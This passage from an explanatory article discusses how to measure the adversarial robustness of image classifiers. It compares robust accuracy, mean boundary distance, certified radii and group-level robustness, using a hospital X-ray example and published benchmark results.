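The area under this curve is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 4 levels. The mean of the five distances is also 4. The two are always equal, because each of n test inputs adds 1/n to the height of the curve from a budget of zero up to m(x). Its contribution is a strip with an area of m(x)/n, and the strips add up to the mean:

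area under the robustness curve = (1/n) × sum of m(x) over the n test inputs

The identity holds only if misclassified inputs count as zero. An average of boundary distances, like the one in the DeepFool paper, can be larger because a misclassified input may be far from the boundary.

If the evaluator tests budgets only up to some maximum, the area up to that maximum equals the mean distance, counting every larger distance as the maximum. In the example, stopping at 8 levels changes the distance of 10 to 8 and lowers the mean to 3.6.

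The identity also bounds the mean distance when an evaluator knows only a few points on the curve. For example, the Tübingen study's counts for the first direction give five points on each network's curve. A curve cannot rise between these points, so the area under the adversarially trained network's curve, up to a budget of 2, is between 0.64 and 1.22. The ordinary network's curve reaches zero by 0.5, so by the same calculation its mean distance is between 0.06 and 0.19. Adversarial training therefore more than tripled the mean distance that the search found.

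### Other summaries of the distances

The robustness curve contains every distance in the test set, though not which image each belongs to. Any single figure leaves out some of this information. For the five X-rays, the common choices give:

| Summary | Value | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4 levels | 40% | how many distances exceed 4 |
| Mean distance | 4 | the inputs farthest from misclassification |
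| Median distance | 3 | the input in the middle |
| Mean of 1/distance, without the misclassified X-ray | 0.4 | the inputs nearest to misclassification |
| Share at or below 4 levels, with their mean distance | 60%, 1.33 | the inputs within the threshold |

If the most robust X-ray moved from 10 levels to 30, the mean distance would double to 8, but the mean of the reciprocals would only fall from 0.40 to 0.38. If the most fragile correctly classified X-ray moved from 1 level to 0.1, the mean distance would only fall to 3.82, but the mean of the reciprocals would rise to 2.65. Neither change would affect the median or robust accuracy at 4 levels.

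Sridhar (2026) proposes a recent version of the reciprocal, the "attackability" score, in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*. The score is the average of 1/distance over the data set, so a high score means that many inputs are fragile. Sridhar adds 0.00000001 to each distance to avoid dividing by zero, but a misclassified input with a distance of zero would still contribute 100 million to the sum. An evaluator who assigns misclassified inputs a distance of zero therefore has to leave them out of the average and report them separately.

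Sridhar applies the score to a bird classifier that first rates each photograph on 312 concepts, such as "has curved beak", and then predicts the species from the ratings. The distances therefore measure changes to the ratings, not the pixels. A new training method reduced the average attackability from 3.8054 to 0.0005 and raised the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200. But each rating lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of ratings can be at most √312 (about 17.7) apart, and a perturbation of 4,200 would need ratings far outside the range the model can produce. The distance formula ignores these limits, so the figure doesn't realistically measure how much more robust the model became.

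Sridhar also reports percentiles of the score. The score's 95th percentile corresponds to the 5th percentile of the distances, the distance that 5% of the inputs do not exceed. This describes the least robust inputs in the test set without letting one extreme input dominate. But if the model misclassifies more than 5% of the inputs, the 5th percentile of the distance to misclassification is zero.

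The last row of the table follows a 2016 proposal by Bastani and colleagues. Their "adversarial frequency" is the share of inputs whose distance is at or below a threshold, and their "adversarial severity" is the mean distance among those inputs. The two figures need to appear together because the mean distance can fall, which looks like a deterioration, even when the model has become more robust. If the X-ray at 3 levels improved to 5, it would pass the threshold of 4, and the frequency would fall from 60% to 40%. The mean distance would also fall, from 1.33 to 0.5, because it would now cover only the two X-rays with the smallest distances.

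An average over successful attacks has a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) includes such an average among its 23 metrics. The metric is the average ratio of the size of a successful perturbation to the size of the original image, and it is used to judge how visible the perturbations are. If an attack fails on the most robust images, the average excludes them. As a measure of the model, it would therefore understate the typical distance when many attacks fail.

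### The test inputs

A model's robust accuracy also depends on which inputs the evaluator tests, even for the same task. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) give an example of two versions of a task that both allow perfect accuracy but differ greatly in robustness.

Suppose images consist of 3,072 random values between 0 and 1, and the true class depends only on whether the first value is above 1/2. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can fool a perfect classifier only when the first value is within 8/255 of 1/2. This is the case for 6.3% of the images. Ding and colleagues then rearrange the images with a reversible map, so that the class depends on whether the average of all the values is above 1/2. Perfect accuracy is still possible, because the map loses no information. But the average of so many random values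 is nearly always close to 1/2, and an attacker can shift it by moving every value at once. They prove that the share of images that an attacker can now change is at least

1 − 1/(4dε²)

where d is the number of values. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this is 91.7%. Robust accuracy falls from 93.7% to at most 8.3%, while ordinary accuracy stays at 100%.

Real images show a similar effect. Ding and colleagues used a training method that comes with a proof of robustness on MNIST digits whose pixels they had rounded to black or white. At most 3.00% of the test digits were misclassified or open to attack. On the original digits, which also have grey pixels, this upper bound was 37.70%. In another experiment, they adjusted the brightness of CIFAR-10 images with gamma correction, then adversarially trained and tested a new model on each version. Robust accuracy changed with the adjustment, even though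 each model was tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. A hospital whose scanner produces darker X-rays than those in a published test may therefore get a different robust accuracy, even if it retrains the model on its own images.

### The number of test inputs

A test set is a sample, so robust accuracy also has sampling error. For a robust accuracy of p on n independently chosen inputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

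| Inputs | Standard error at 60% | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57% to 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 59% to 61% |

Scionis and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The confidence interval around a robustness estimate accounts only for sampling error from the choice of images. It does not account for an attack that is too weak, which makes the estimate too high no matter how many images are tested.

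Two models can be compared more precisely if both are tested on the same images, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose one model withstands the attack on 61 more of 10,000 images than another, a lead of 0.61 percentage points. If their results differ on 500 images, the standard error of the lead is about √500/10,000, or 0.22 points, and the lead is probably real. If they differ on 2,000 images, the standard error is about 0.45 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

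### RobustBench and the fixed budget

An evaluator has to choose a norm and a budget before reporting robust accuracy, and for years researchers also chose their own attacks. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by 2021, but it was often unclear which defences worked and which only defeated the attacks they were tested against. They built RobustBench to make the results comparable, with one fixed budget per norm for each data set, at values researchers had already settled on. CIFAR-100 has the same two budgets as CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

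RobustBench also standardizes the attack by using AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images on which the previous ones failed. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes. Another looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the last uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Users do not have to tune any settings. For almost all the models that Croce and colleagues tested, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracies than the original papers reported.

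To keep the attack reliable, RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often hinder standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard therefore covers only some proposed defences.

For each image, AutoAttack reports only whether it found a misclassification within the budget, not a distance. To draw a curve from its results, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets for each model. The convention of using one budget per norm simplifies evaluation but reduces the curve to a single point next to the ordinary accuracy.

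RobustBench's leaderboard from late 2020 and its copies from April 2026 show how far the best published models have come at 8/255 in ℓ∞:

| Leaderboard | Ordinary accuracy of the top model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, April 2026 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024. The top CIFAR-100 model and a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 70.69% come from the same paper and have the same architecture. Much of the gap in robust accuracy between the two data sets therefore comes from the task, since CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten.

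The leaderboard has separate columns for the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has found. The model with 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is now second, because a different attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. Another model's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues repeated one of AutoAttack's four attacks from 30 random starting points. For one entry, a proof shows that robust accuracy is at least 32.24% and an attack shows that it is at most 32.64%, so the uncertainty on the test set is only 0.4 points, though the model's ordinary accuracy is just 44.73%.

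Even if the top model's two figures are accurate, they describe its curve only roughly. The distance to misclassification is zero for about 6% of the test images, at most 8/255 for another 20%, and greater than 8/255 for the remaining 74%. Counting every distance above 8/255 as 8/255 gives a mean between 5.9/255 and 7.5/255. The figures do not show how far beyond 8/255 the most robust images lie, or whether the 20% fail at 1/255 or only at 7/255.

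Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the whole curve, partly because the curves of two models can cross. They compare 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. For each image, they take the largest distance that any tested model achieves, and draw the curve of an imaginary model that achieves all of these distances. A real model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. By the area identity, this score equals the model's mean distance divided by the mean of the largest distances.

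This score doesn't require choosing a budget, but like any mean it gives the most weight to the largest values, which here come from images that are already far from misclassification. A model's score can improve because those images move even farther away, perhaps beyond the point where the true class changes, while its fragile images stay just as fragile. The score also depends on which models are compared, so adding a very robust model can lower the other models' scores even though they haven't changed.

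## When the two measures give different answers

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two X-ray models, A and B. It measures each model's ℓ∞ distance to misclassification on the same ten X-rays, in brightness levels (units of 1/255). For A, the distance is 9 on seven X-rays and 0 on the other three, which A mislabels. For B, it is 20 on five X-rays, 7 on four and 0 on one.

| | Model A | Model B |
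|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 6 levels | 70% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at 8 levels | 70% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at 12 levels | 0% | 50% |
| Mean distance | 6.3 | 12.8 |

A leads only at budgets from 7 to just under 9 levels. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 is in this range, so a leaderboard using that budget would rank A first. B leads at all other budgets below 20, and its mean distance is twice A's.

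### One X-ray under two models

None of these figures depends on which X-ray has which distance. Suppose the distances pair up like this:

| Number of X-rays | Distance under A | Distance under B | Withstands 8 levels under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | B only |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | neither |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | both |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | A only |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | A only |

Whichever model the hospital buys, the other would be more robust on some patients' X-rays. A ranks first against the 8-level attack, but two of the ten X-rays withstand that attack only under B. Four X-rays are farther from misclassification under A, even though B has the greater mean distance.

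With a different pairing, the number of X-rays that withstand 8 levels only under B could range from zero to three, but A's lead would still be 20 percentage points. The five X-rays with a distance of 20 levels under B would also still be farther from misclassification under B than under A, because no distance under A exceeds 9.

### Ranking changes among published models

The rankings of published models also change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their 30 models at ten budgets per norm and ranked the models at each budget. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, all ten models moved by at least two. Some of these moves may mean little, because most models' robust accuracies are close to zero at large budgets, where a few of the 1,000 test images can shift a model by several places.

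Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by ranking models with the Defense Optimality Index, the area-based score described earlier. The larger of the two models' distances for each X-ray averages 14.3 across the ten X-rays, so A scores 6.3/14.3, or 44%, and B scores 12.8/14.3, or 90%.

The index can conflict with robust accuracy at the usual budget. The table lists three pairs of models by the paper's labels and the developers' surnames.

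| Test | Model | Robust accuracy at the usual budget | Defense Optimality Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | C19 (Wang) | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| | C9 (Maini) | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | C4 (Cui) | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| | C6 (Gowal) | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | I3 (Rodriguez-Munoz) | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| | I9 (Singh) | 54.0% | 83.9% |

The two ImageNet models, I9 and I3, differ in robust accuracy by a single test image at the usual budget, but the index ranks I9 first and I3 fourth.

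In the ℓ2 pair, C19 and C9 have almost the same index score, but C19 withstands the attack on 114 more of the 1,000 images at a budget of 0.5. C9 makes up for this at larger budgets. C19 is therefore the better choice for a user who expects only small perturbations, although C9 is slightly better on the index. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

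A high rank also applies only to the norm in which it was measured. C6 has the highest index on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ but ranks 16th of 20 in ℓ2. C8, a model trained to resist ℓ1 perturbations, ranks third in ℓ2 and 16th in ℓ∞.

No model has an index of 100%, which would require it to have the largest distance on every image. Even C6, with 87.7%, has a smaller distance than a lower-ranked model on some images. Attack error may explain part of the gap between the models' indexes and 100%, since the largest of 20 estimated distances is the one most likely to be an overestimate.

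### Randomised smoothing

Averages can also mislead when the distances come from proofs instead of attacks. Much of the evidence concerns randomised smoothing, a method that turns any base classifier into a smoothed one. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the base classifier on them and returns the most frequent label.

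Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy. As *RRISE* (2026) recounts, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above 1/2, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than the following radius can change the smoothed classifier's label:

certified radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula is the earlier relation for random noise and a flat boundary, p = Φ(d/σ), solved for the distance d. Among all base classifiers with the same p at an image, one with a flat boundary loses its majority after the smallest shift of the image, so the radius is a lower bound on the shift needed for any of the others. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, the certified radius is 1. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

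Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate it from n noisy copies. They then replace p with a lower limit that has at most an α chance of being too high, where α is usually 0.1%. Even if all n copies get the same label, this limit is only α^(1/n), so the largest radius evaluators can prove with n copies is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), or about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues used up to that many per ImageNet image. *RRISE* puts the total at over 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images.

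With fewer copies, the cap can determine the result. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies, which limits the certified radius to at most about 1.83σ. For one data set and model, the median certified radius was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. All three values are at the cap, so the number of copies limited the radius for at least half of the inputs, and their true distances could be much larger.

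### The average certified radius

Researchers often compare smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius, in which misclassified images count as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a useless classifier can make this average as large as it likes:

1. Take a data set with K classes and a classifier that always answers with the most common one. At least 1/K of the images belong to that class.
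2. Noise never changes this classifier's answer, so all n copies of an image agree. Every image of the most common class gets the largest possible radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).
3. The average over the whole data set is therefore at least σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))/K.
4. As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and its Φ⁻¹ grows without limit. The average exceeds any chosen value M once n is greater than log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

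The constant classifier's average radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.1%, the usual 100,000 copies per image give an average of 0.38, and reaching 0.4 takes about 218,000. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, real models in the same paper score between 0.534 and 0.844 at this noise level. If σ is not fixed, however, more noise raises the constant classifier's average, because its radius grows in proportion to σ.

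This weakness also occurs outside randomised smoothing. A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so no perturbation can make it mislabel the images it gets right. Those images have an infinite distance to misclassification, which makes any mean that includes them infinite too.

The problem is easier to see with fewer classes. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes and noise of σ = 1. One gives every image the same label. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of each image.

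| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always ranks higher. The 90% classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius has no limit. Most users would still prefer the 90% classifier, because it is right on every image and the constant classifier is right on only half.

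Under the radius formula, a given increase in p also adds far more to the radius of an easy image than to that of a hard one. With σ = 1, raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to an image's radius. Raising p from 0 to 76% on another image adds about as much, and raising it from 0 to 49% adds nothing.

Sun and colleagues found this preference in the training methods that researchers had developed. The simplest method, Gaussian training, trains the base classifier on noisy images. The five later methods they tested all had higher average radii on CIFAR-10, but they also classified fewer images correctly at all three noise levels. These are the results for σ = 0.5, with CAT-RS as the best of the five:

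| | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| Correct, no perturbation | 68.7% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| Correct and certified at 0.25 | 57.6% | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Correct and certified at 0.5 | 45.7% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| Correct and certified at 1 | 23.7% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| Correct and certified at 1.5 | 9.4% | 27.1% | 29.0% |

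The last column shows results for a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the average radius. Partway through training, it discards images if the model still misclassifies most of their noisy copies. It then gives more weight to images with a large radius and looks for noise that still causes errors on them. The method discarded 20% of the training images at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1, and achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at every noise level tested. Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition model could have a high average radius and still never learn some people's faces.

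The average radius influenced the field a lot. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that adapted a model and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on the average alone, without improving results at every radius.

Sun and colleagues also accept that the newer methods made real progress. At a radius of 1, CAT-RS certifies 38.5% of the images, compared with 23.7% for Gaussian training. Whether this gain is worth losing 6.4 points of ordinary accuracy depends on the perturbations a user expects. They recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, measured with about 100,000 copies. A user can then work out the certified accuracy for any radius and any smaller number of copies without running the model again.

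### Reasons to keep averages

Mean distance can change even when robust accuracy at a single budget does not. If model B's four X-rays with a distance of 7 levels had a distance of 1 instead, its robust accuracy at 8 levels would stay at 50%, but its mean distance would fall from 12.8 to 10.4.

General results are also easier to prove for averages. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how much certified accuracy a model loses when the evaluator uses fewer noisy copies. The loss at a single radius depends on the model and the data, so the paper makes no general claim about it and instead derives a formula for the loss averaged over a range of radii.

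Some averages take very little compute. The GREAT Score, published in 2024, uses only the model's outputs on images from a generative model and needs no attacks. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, report that it is about 2,000 times faster than attack-based methods. Their own version of it ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models, and that ranking had a correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench's.

Shah and colleagues describe each image's score as a certified lower bound on its ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, which is doubtful for an ordinary network. The score is about 1.25 times the gap between the softmax probabilities of the correct class and the next most likely class. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a large constant would push the scores of almost all correctly labelled images towards the maximum of 1.25 without moving the decision boundary. The ordinary network in the Tübingen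 study changed its label on 98 of 100 images within a distance of 0.25, so 1.25 can't be a valid bound for those 98 images. The score may still be useful for ranking models.

Capping the distances removes much of the problem with averaging them. If every distance above 12 levels counts as 12, B's mean falls from 12.8 to 8.8, which is still higher than A's 6.3. In the two-class task, a cap of 1 limits the constant classifier to an average of 0.5, while the 90% classifier reaches 1 with enough noisy copies. Choosing a cap is a little like choosing a budget, but the mean still uses every distance below the cap.

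### Differences between groups of inputs

An average over the whole test set can also hide a group of inputs that is much less robust than the rest. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2021) calls this robustness bias. A model has this bias if one group's inputs are significantly closer to or farther from the decision boundary than the other inputs.

In one example, two classifiers are both 100% accurate on points from two groups. Under the first, an attacker with a certain budget can change the label of 70% of the points in one group but only 30% in the other, while under the second the same budget changes 30% in both. A fairness test based only on the models' outputs would not distinguish the two classifiers.

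Earlier work by Zafar and colleagues tried to give groups the same average distance from the decision boundary. Nanda and colleagues argue that, for attacks and noise, comparing the share of each group that lies beyond a given distance is better. Suppose half of one group's X-rays are 1 level from the boundary and half are 19 levels away, while all of another group's are 10 levels away. Both groups have a mean distance of 10, but an attack with a budget of 8 levels can change the classification of half the first group and none of the second.

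In most of their results, however, the summary score is the area under each group's curve relative to the area for all other inputs. By the area identity, this again compares mean distances. Misclassified inputs count as distance zero, so a group can also score badly because the model is less accurate on it, even if its correctly classified inputs are no closer to the boundary.

Nanda and colleagues tested models on several data sets, including UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, where the task was to predict one of five age groups. In every model, people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled "Black" tended to have smaller distances, while children up to 15 and people labelled "Asian" tended to have larger ones. For other groups, such as people over 60, the result depended on the model. The models' accuracy was only 66% to 71%, low enough for errors to affect the scores substantially.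 Nanda and colleagues caution that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and that the race labels are crude.

One study checked its distance estimates by training linear models, for which the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary can be calculated. It divided five data sets into 151 groups by class, race or gender, and tested whether each method correctly identified a group as more or less robust than the rest. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, were each correct for 125 groups. Randomised smoothing was correct for 101. Even for a linear model, an estimate can therefore make a group seem more robust than the rest when it is less robust, or the reverse.

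Later research has mostly compared classes. According to Shah and colleagues, Benz and colleagues found in 2021 that an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points from class to class. Researchers have since developed several training methods to narrow such gaps. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes some that give weak classes more weight during training or attack each class with a different strength, and one that trains directly for the worst class.

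Shah and colleagues split each model's average score into one average per class. Weighted by class size, these averages add up to the overall score. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "automobile" was the strongest in 10. Because the same class is weakest in so many models, much of the weakness probably comes from the images themselves.

They also found that models with higher overall scores tend to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Scale may explain part of this, since doubling every class average also doubles the gap.

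### From 70% of test images to one prediction

Model A has a robust accuracy of 70% at 8 levels. Several assumptions must hold before we can conclude that its prediction for a new patient is 70% likely to be robust.

The 70% figure has to be accurate. But a stronger attack might lower it, and with only ten test X-rays, its standard error is about 14 percentage points.

The new X-ray also has to resemble a random draw from the same source as the test images. A different scanner or mix of patients breaks this assumption.

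Even then, 70% is the chance that the prediction is both correct and robust. Model A may also be locally robust at some or all of the three X-rays it mislabels, so between 70% and 100% of its predictions withstand any change of 8 levels. If the physician knew that the label was correct, she could be more confident that the prediction was robust, because all seven of A's correct predictions withstand such changes. For B, five of the nine correct predictions do, or 56%.

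The budget and the norm must also match the question. None of A's predictions stays correct under every change of 9 levels, so the 70% figure would badly mislead a physician worried about changes of that size.

The most difficult assumption to defend is that the physician knows nothing else about the X-ray that bears on its robustness. She has at least seen the label. Suppose a larger test covers 1,000 X-rays, of which 700 withstand the attack:

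| Model's label | X-rays | Withstand the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "normal" | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| "pneumonia" | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

If her patient's label is "pneumonia", the relevant figure is 30%. She could narrow the group further by age, scanner or logit margin, and the figure might change each time. Estimates for narrower groups are less precise because they rest on fewer test images. The standard error is about 1.4 points for all 1,000 X-rays, 3.2 points for the 200 labelled "pneumonia" and 10 points for a group of 20 with the same 30% share.

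If every assumption holds, 70% is a reasonable estimate before anybody examines the X-ray. But the X-ray's boundary distance is fixed, so the model either is or isn't locally robust there at 8 levels. The 70% reflects the physician's uncertainty about the X-ray, which she can reduce by measuring the distance.

### When the attacker chooses the input

The right measure depends on who chooses the input. If an attacker can alter each submitted image but cannot choose which images are submitted, the evaluator needs the model's robust accuracy at the attacker's perturbation budget. A hospital deciding which model to buy also needs a model-level measure, because it does not yet know whose X-rays the model will classify.

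An attacker who can choose the image will look for a fragile one. If a model's robust accuracy is 70%, the chance that an attack fails on all of ten randomly drawn images is 0.7^10, or less than 3%. An insurance fraudster who has many X-rays to choose from and needs only one false diagnosis will almost certainly succeed. A high mean distance offers little protection against this, so an evaluator needs to know how many images lie within the attacker's budget, how close the nearest ones are to the decision boundary, and which groups they belong to.

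*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measured how often adversarial examples made with one model also fooled another, depending on which set of images the attack started from. The table gives the average success rates for projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Starting images | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner attack |
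|---|---|---|
| All 19,025 | 67.2% | 26.7% |
| Hardest tenth | 52.6% | 12.3% |
| Easiest tenth | 86.0% | 56.9% |

An attacker who uses the Carlini–Wagner attack more than doubles the success rate by choosing images from the easiest tenth. Chance alone also changed the success rate, which ranged from 61.7% to 74.0% for projected gradient descent across random samples of 1,000 images from the full set.

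The physician's situation is the reverse, because the input is already fixed. It is her patient's X-ray, and how robust other patients' X-rays are does not affect it. She needs its boundary distance under the model the hospital uses, measured in a norm that suits the changes she is worried about.

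## What an attack must deliver for each measure

The physician will usually have to rely on an attack to find the boundary distance of her patient's X-ray. An attack that measures robust accuracy well may estimate distances poorly, but even an attack that never finds the smallest perturbation may give her the information she needs.

### Five uses of an attack

| Task | What the attack must find | When an unnecessarily large perturbation does harm |
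|---|---|---|
| Cause one error | an adversarial example for any one input | never, if the attacker can still use it |
| Measure robust accuracy | for each test input, whether an adversarial example exists within one budget | only if it exceeds the budget |
| Measure distances | the smallest perturbation for every input | always |
| Rank inputs by distance | perturbations whose sizes are in the right order | only if it changes the order |
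| Check one prediction | a perturbation whose size is predictably close to the boundary distance | only if the excess is unpredictable |

Suppose a model labels four X-rays correctly, and their ℓ∞ boundary distances are 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness levels. A hospital runs three different attacks on them:

| | X-ray 1 | X-ray 2 | X-ray 3 | X-ray 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
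| Fixed-budget attack at 8 levels | 8 | 8 | none found | none found |
| Doubling attack | 4 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Uneven attack | 2 | 5 | 13 | 12 |

The fixed-budget attack gives the correct robust accuracy of 50% at 8 levels, but it cannot show that X-ray 1 is more fragile than X-ray 2.

The doubling attack finds perturbations twice as large as necessary, so it gives a robust accuracy of 75%. It still ranks the X-rays correctly, which is enough for a radiologist who only wants to review the most fragile ones first. Anyone who knows about the doubling can also halve the results to get the exact distances.

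The uneven attack finds the exact distance for three X-rays and overestimates by only 11% on average. It gives the correct robust accuracy but incorrectly ranks X-ray 3 above X-ray 4. If the physician asks whether X-ray 3 withstands every change of 10 levels, the attack's result wrongly suggests that it does, and she can't detect the error from the result alone.

The tasks also differ in when an attack can stop. When measuring robust accuracy, it can stop at the first adversarial example within the budget. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed about 195 passes through the network per image for a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 0%. For a model with about 68%, it needed almost 6,700, because it had to finish its search on every image for which it found no adversarial example.

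An attack that measures distance has to continue after its first success, since a smaller perturbation may also succeed. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) therefore describes attacks without a fixed budget as particularly relevant for measuring input margins.

### The direction of error

A failed or loose attack can only overstate a model's robustness at an input, so more computation can lower the estimated distance but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save time when comparing a new model with an established one, testing the established model with 12,000 passes per image and the new one with 4,000. If the new model's robustness curve is already lower at every budget, they can reject it, because the remaining 8,000 passes could not raise its curve.

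This shows which model would do worse in the full test, but not necessarily which is less robust. The established model's curve may also be too high, and a stronger attack might lower it below the other model's curve.

A comparison of distances can be wrong in either direction, even though each measured distance can only be too large. The uneven attack reversed the order of two X-rays, and the same can happen with two models.

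An attack can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary and a verifier can underestimate it, so Marro and Lombardi point out that the two methods can complement each other. If a verifier proves local robustness up to 4 levels and an attack succeeds at 6, only the budgets between 4 and 6 remain undecided. A heuristic attack cannot prove that the model is locally robust at 5 levels, however often it fails.

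Some fast methods estimate the distance without finding an adversarial example or proving a lower bound. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the CLEVER score as an example and stresses that such an estimate is not a certificate.

### Predictable overestimates

Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack can be useful for checking predictions even if it is not especially good at finding small perturbations. Checking local robustness requires only the distance to the boundary, not the nearest adversarial example. If an attack always overestimates that distance by 10%, dividing its result by 1.1 gives the exact value. They conclude that such an attack is as good as an exact one for many practical purposes. They made this argument while developing Counter-Attack, a system that checks each prediction by attacking its input.

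Suppose an attack overestimates every distance by 5%, and the physician wants to know whether her X-ray withstands 8 levels. The attack gives the wrong answer only if the true distance is between 7.62 and 8 levels, because 7.62 × 1.05 is about 8. Dividing every estimate by 1.05 removes these errors.

Now suppose the attack is exact on half of the X-rays and overestimates the others by 10%. The average overestimate is still 5%, but the same correction no longer works:

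| | X-ray U | X-ray V |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Overestimate | 0% | 10% |
| Attack's result | 8.2 | 8.58 |
| Result divided by 1.05 | 7.81 | 8.17 |
| Withstands 8 levels? | yes | no |
| Answer after correction | no | yes |

The correction leaves the answer for V wrong and makes the answer for U wrong too. The two X-rays are also in the wrong order, and dividing both results by the same number cannot change that order.

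If the true distances are spread evenly between 0 and 20 levels, the uniform attack misjudges 1.9% of the X-rays before correction and none afterwards. The uneven attack misjudges 1.8% before correction and 1.9% afterwards. About half of its errors are now false alarms, in which a robust prediction looks fragile.

The hospital could instead divide by 1.1, the largest overestimate. No fragile prediction would then pass the test at 8 levels, but 2% of the X-rays would cause false alarms. Marro and Lombardi make this trade-off with quantile regression. They fit a straight line that converts an attack's result into a corrected distance, and choose what share of the true distances should fall below the line. If they choose 1%, the corrected distance should be too large for only about 1% of inputs.

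Any correction gives up the proof that comes with an uncorrected result, which is an altered image showing that the model is not locally robust at that budget. If the attack finds a perturbation of 8.2 levels and the correction reduces this to 7.8, nobody has an adversarial example within 8 levels, so it could be wrong to conclude that the model is not locally robust at 8 levels.

The argument also depends on the overestimate being stable, first across inputs. If the overestimate varied only with the label the model assigns, the hospital could calculate one correction for "normal" and another for "pneumonia". But if the X-rays with large overestimates look no different from the others, the best the hospital can do is use a cautious correction.

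The overestimate must also be stable across models, or the hospital has to calibrate the correction for its own model. In Marro and Lombardi's tests on small networks, a pool of seven attacks overestimated the distance by 0.18% to 9.50% on average, depending on the network. A correction based on the lowest figure would be nearly useless for the network with the highest. At a budget of 8 levels, a uniform overestimate of 9.5% would still miss every failure at a true distance between about 7.3 and 8 levels.

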